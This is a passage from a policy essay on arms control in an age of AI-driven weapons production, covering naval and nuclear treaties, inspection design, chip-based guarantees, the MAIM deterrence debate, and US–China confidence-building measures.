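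A state could also make a lead harder to get by sheltering and scattering its own forces, which it can do without anyone's agreement. If a rival then needed 20,000 extra drones to threaten those forces, the breakout time in the last row would rise from two months to five.

### Two treaties that counted weapons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Jervis's best example of a stabilising settlement, limited battleships. It had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because foreign naval officers would have noticed a violation long before the ship was ready to fight. A battleship took about three years to build, only a few shipyards were big enough, and the five signatories had agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years.

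The navies competed instead in whatever the treaty did not restrict. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so several navies built many of them until some of the powers agreed to further limits in 1930. Negotiators had also foreseen that states might convert civilian ships, so they banned preparing merchant ships for use as warships, except for strengthening the decks to carry guns of up to six inches.

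Japan got around the limits on aircraft carriers by designing submarine support ships for quick conversion into carriers. It started building three between 1933 and 1935, and each later became a carrier after about a year's work. Rivals who counted only Japan's carriers would have missed these ships.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but President Trump called for a new and better treaty. Russia then said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Without inspections, neither government can be as sure as before that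 the other is complying.

The United States and Russia can both expand their deployed forces quickly even without AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, has estimated that each could roughly double its deployed warheads by loading spare ones onto its existing missiles and bombers. New START did not limit the spares. Either country could load its bombers within days or weeks, but loading missiles and submarines would take months or longer.

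### What would inspectors have to see?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also teach inspectors how to attack the country they are inspecting. Iraq had some reason to fear this in the 1990s, when, according to former inspectors, American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

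Suppose a state hides 200 missile launchers among 2,000 shelters. A rival has 1,000 missiles, each with an even chance of destroying a launcher in the shelter it hits. If the rival has to guess, it destroys about 50 launchers and 150 survive. If inspectors have told it where the launchers are, it can fire five missiles at each, and only about six survive.

A better-designed inspection can avoid most of this risk. Suppose each permitted launcher carries a tag that is hard to forge, and inspectors may open 40 shelters of their choice. If the state has hidden 100 untagged launchers in other shelters, the inspectors have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would also see about four permitted launchers, but the state could move those afterwards. Researchers call this approach structured transparency, because the two sides design the inspection to answer one agreed question and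 reveal little else.

Tags work for launchers because launchers have no civilian use. But a factory that makes delivery drones might need only new software and a different final assembly step to make armed ones, so inspectors might find nothing wrong until it switched. Monitoring the plants that make explosives or fill warheads might work better, because there are fewer of them and they are harder to disguise. This would be less effective against drones that carry sensors or jammers instead of explosives.

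Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy, so an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose commercial and military secrets. Nuclear energy is easier to inspect because it is confined to a small number of sites, and a visit to a power station reveals little about the country's army.

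They also expect AI to make weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so it could look like a self-steering cargo ship. They think converting civilian systems for military use could take hours instead of months. That is plausible for software, but a cargo ship would still need missiles and someone to install them.

Governments can create visible differences between military and civilian technology where none exist. In the early 1960s the superpowers kept their long-range missiles and their space rockets in similar ways. They later put the missiles in hardened underground silos and left the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and AI companies to deliberately create a similar difference between military and civilian AI. Members would have to put digital watermarks in military AI,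 run it on separate hardware and accept audits. They would refuse to share advanced military AI with countries that rejected the rules.

Companies might join to protect their sales. American chemical firms accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

A state that cheats can leave out the watermark, so watermarks would help only if other members could recognise a military system without one. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if a secret advantage would be small and brief. Fast factories make that less likely, because a month's head start could yield thousands of weapons. The cartel would regulate the AI inside weapons, so a member could follow its rules and still build as many weapons as it liked.

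### Guarantees built into AI chips

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a way to verify what a state does with AI without requiring it to hand over its code. Each advanced AI chip would have a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders that the chip's owner had followed agreed rules, or block computations that broke them.

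Rivals would worry about hidden flaws in each other's designs, so two blocs could each supply one processor for a chip that locks itself if the processors' outputs differ. Inspectors would also thoroughly test a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only about 10 per cent for a batch of 100. Sampling might be enough to detect secret training of a large model, which takes a great many chips. It would be a poor defence against theft, since Aarne and Petrie think a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model.

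These guarantees mainly cover AI development. Aarne and Petrie also consider using them to verify machines that software controls, which might one day include automated factories. But they would apply the rules only to the most powerful chips, and many factory robots can run on simpler ones. A state could follow the rules while designing a weapon on monitored chips, then mass-produce it in uninspected plants.

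### Strategies that do not need a treaty

Several researchers have proposed strategies that a government could start without a formal treaty, although some work well only if a rival cooperates. Only some of the strategies would help against a rival that was converting its factories to make weapons as well as training better AI.

| Strategy | Aim | Does it deal with production capacity? |
|---|---|---|
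| Threatened sabotage | Stop a rival from dominating through AI | No, unless states threaten factories too |
| Protection, threats and reassurance | Persuade a rival not to attack AI projects | Partly, because the same measures can protect factories |
| Riding out the race | Avoid disaster whoever leads in AI | Partly, by preparing to counter a rival's new weapons |
| Demonstrated restraint | Convince rivals that the leader will not threaten their survival | Indirectly, through what the leader does with its strength |
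| Confidence-building measures | Prevent accidents and misunderstandings | Not at present |

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter one another from racing to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks that quietly spoil a model's training and go as far as bombing data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep an attack from growing into a war, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

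RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected to MAIM almost at once in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Michael Mazarr has since restated the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either country could find and hit the right targets, and he argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first, at a moment nobody has defined. MAIM may also encourage haste, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to block the attack.

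Supporters of MAIM reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers) that sabotage would be self-defence, and that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

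Delaney also put numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead:

1. There is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
2. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months.
3. If it did, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

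Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work as its supporters describe. But the same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. Although the estimates are one person's guesses, anyone who finds them reasonable should want strong evidence that a race without such threats would be more dangerous.

Sabotage would also do little to stop a rival whose AI was already good enough to run its factories, because spoiling the training of the next model would leave the current one working. A state could threaten the factories as well, but an advanced economy has far more factories than large data centres, and attacking them would be hard to distinguish from starting an ordinary war. Iran was still making missiles after repeated strikes on its missile industry.

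### Protection, threats and reassurance

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller examines how a state could persuade a rival not to attack its AI projects. The state could protect the projects, threaten to retaliate, or give the rival less reason to attack.

Owners can protect data centres by hiding and hardening them, guarding them against hackers and building spares. Most of the cost comes at the start, and an attacker can still look for whatever the owner left exposed. Protection also deters less when an attacker would lose little by failing. A government might not send bombers on a mission with a 5 per cent chance of success, but it might well try a cyberattack with the same odds.

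Threats of retaliation cost less, because the United States and China already have the forces to carry them out. Such threats are believable against a large missile attack, but less so against a small act of sabotage, which may not seem worth a war, or an attack that nobody can trace.

A state could reassure its rivals by sharing technology, being open about its AI projects, or even deliberately leaving those projects vulnerable. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals pay more attention to a government's actions than to its words. He also thinks the leader in AI should avoid exaggerating how much military power AI will bring, though he admits that companies seeking investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

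These approaches can conflict, because a state cannot make its data centres both well protected and vulnerable enough to reassure rivals. Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should avoid the very best cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and intervene without bombs. Mueller prefers measures with few of these drawbacks, such as resilience and better ways to trace attacks.

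A spare missile plant is more threatening to rivals than a spare data centre. Both provide a backup if the first site fails, but the second missile plant could also double a state's output of missiles, and a rival would have to plan for that. The state could reduce the alarm by spreading its existing production over more sites instead of adding to it, though production would be somewhat less efficient.

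### Riding out the race

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare for a race towards AGI without depending entirely on winning it. The strategy would not slow AI down, but would make the American AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter enemy forces that AI is changing quickly.

Rideout is more relevant to fast arming than the other strategies because it emphasizes countering new forces. It could help a state respond faster to a breakout, or increase the number of weapons a rival would need for a dangerous lead. Its main weakness is that a rival may see the preparations as a build-up, since the same factories could make attack weapons. The strategy would be less alarming if the new forces were visibly defensive, as Drexler proposes, but checking that they were would again raise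 the problem of inspection.

Under Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence on the other's progress, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and prepare its society for cyberattacks and other dangers from AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, which would give both countries time to adjust. He accepts that leaders might be tempted to attack if progress were sudden. His proposal does not limit sudden progress in weapons production, which would create the same temptation.

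### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy. They discuss two broad ways to make such a decision believable. A government can ensure that it would lose something by breaking its word, or it can take steps that make domination difficult or impossible.

A public promise is a simple way for a state to commit itself, because a leader who breaks it may lose support at home and trust abroad. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries usually punish a government for broken promises in their later dealings with it, but a state that dominated them all might not care.

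Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how an AI behaves. Delaney considers a stronger version, in which the AI would also stop anyone from creating a successor without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint. To trust even this stronger promise, a rival would also need to verify that the United States had no second AI with different rules.

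Restraint of this kind would limit what a state does with its power but not how quickly it can arm, so the commitment problem remains. A longer breakout time would ease it somewhat, because a promise to keep a small arsenal is more convincing from a state that would need a year to build a large one than from a state that would need a month. A government could therefore make its promise more believable by giving up, in front of foreign observers, something slow to replace, such as spare capacity for making explosives.

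### Talking before something goes wrong

Confidence-building measures are mostly voluntary steps that help rivals avoid accidents and misunderstandings. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments would use it to share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

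Such measures are easy to accept because they require little. A state secretly preparing a breakout could attend every meeting and might use them to mislead its rivals. Such measures work better when both sides are honest but nervous. In 1909, for example, Britain ordered extra battleships because it had overestimated how fast Germany was building.

Horowitz's proposal covers how military systems behave once deployed. Governments could extend it to production by giving notice before they converted a large plant or sharply increased output, much as some already do before missile tests. An unannounced conversion would then be a warning in itself, and officials would spend less time arguing about what it meant. A notice would not, however, prove that the plans were peaceful.

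The United States and China have recently started to build this kind of contact. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 American officials proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi visited the White House soon afterwards, and the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the dialogue was due to meet by November. China described the visit more vaguely, saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI".

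Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

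Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the September agreements have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI. She thinks they are better judged as confidence-building measures than as arms control. By that standard they are useful, because a channel for reporting incidents could keep a malfunctioning drone or a stray cyberattack from being mistaken for the start of a war.

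These measures do not yet cover production. Either country could keep a human in charge of every decision to fire while its factories made ten times as many weapons. The incident channel could help if both governments also let officials use it to ask about suspicious factories. A quick, honest answer could spare the other government weeks of internal argument, and when weapons production is fast, those weeks could determine how far behind a state falls.
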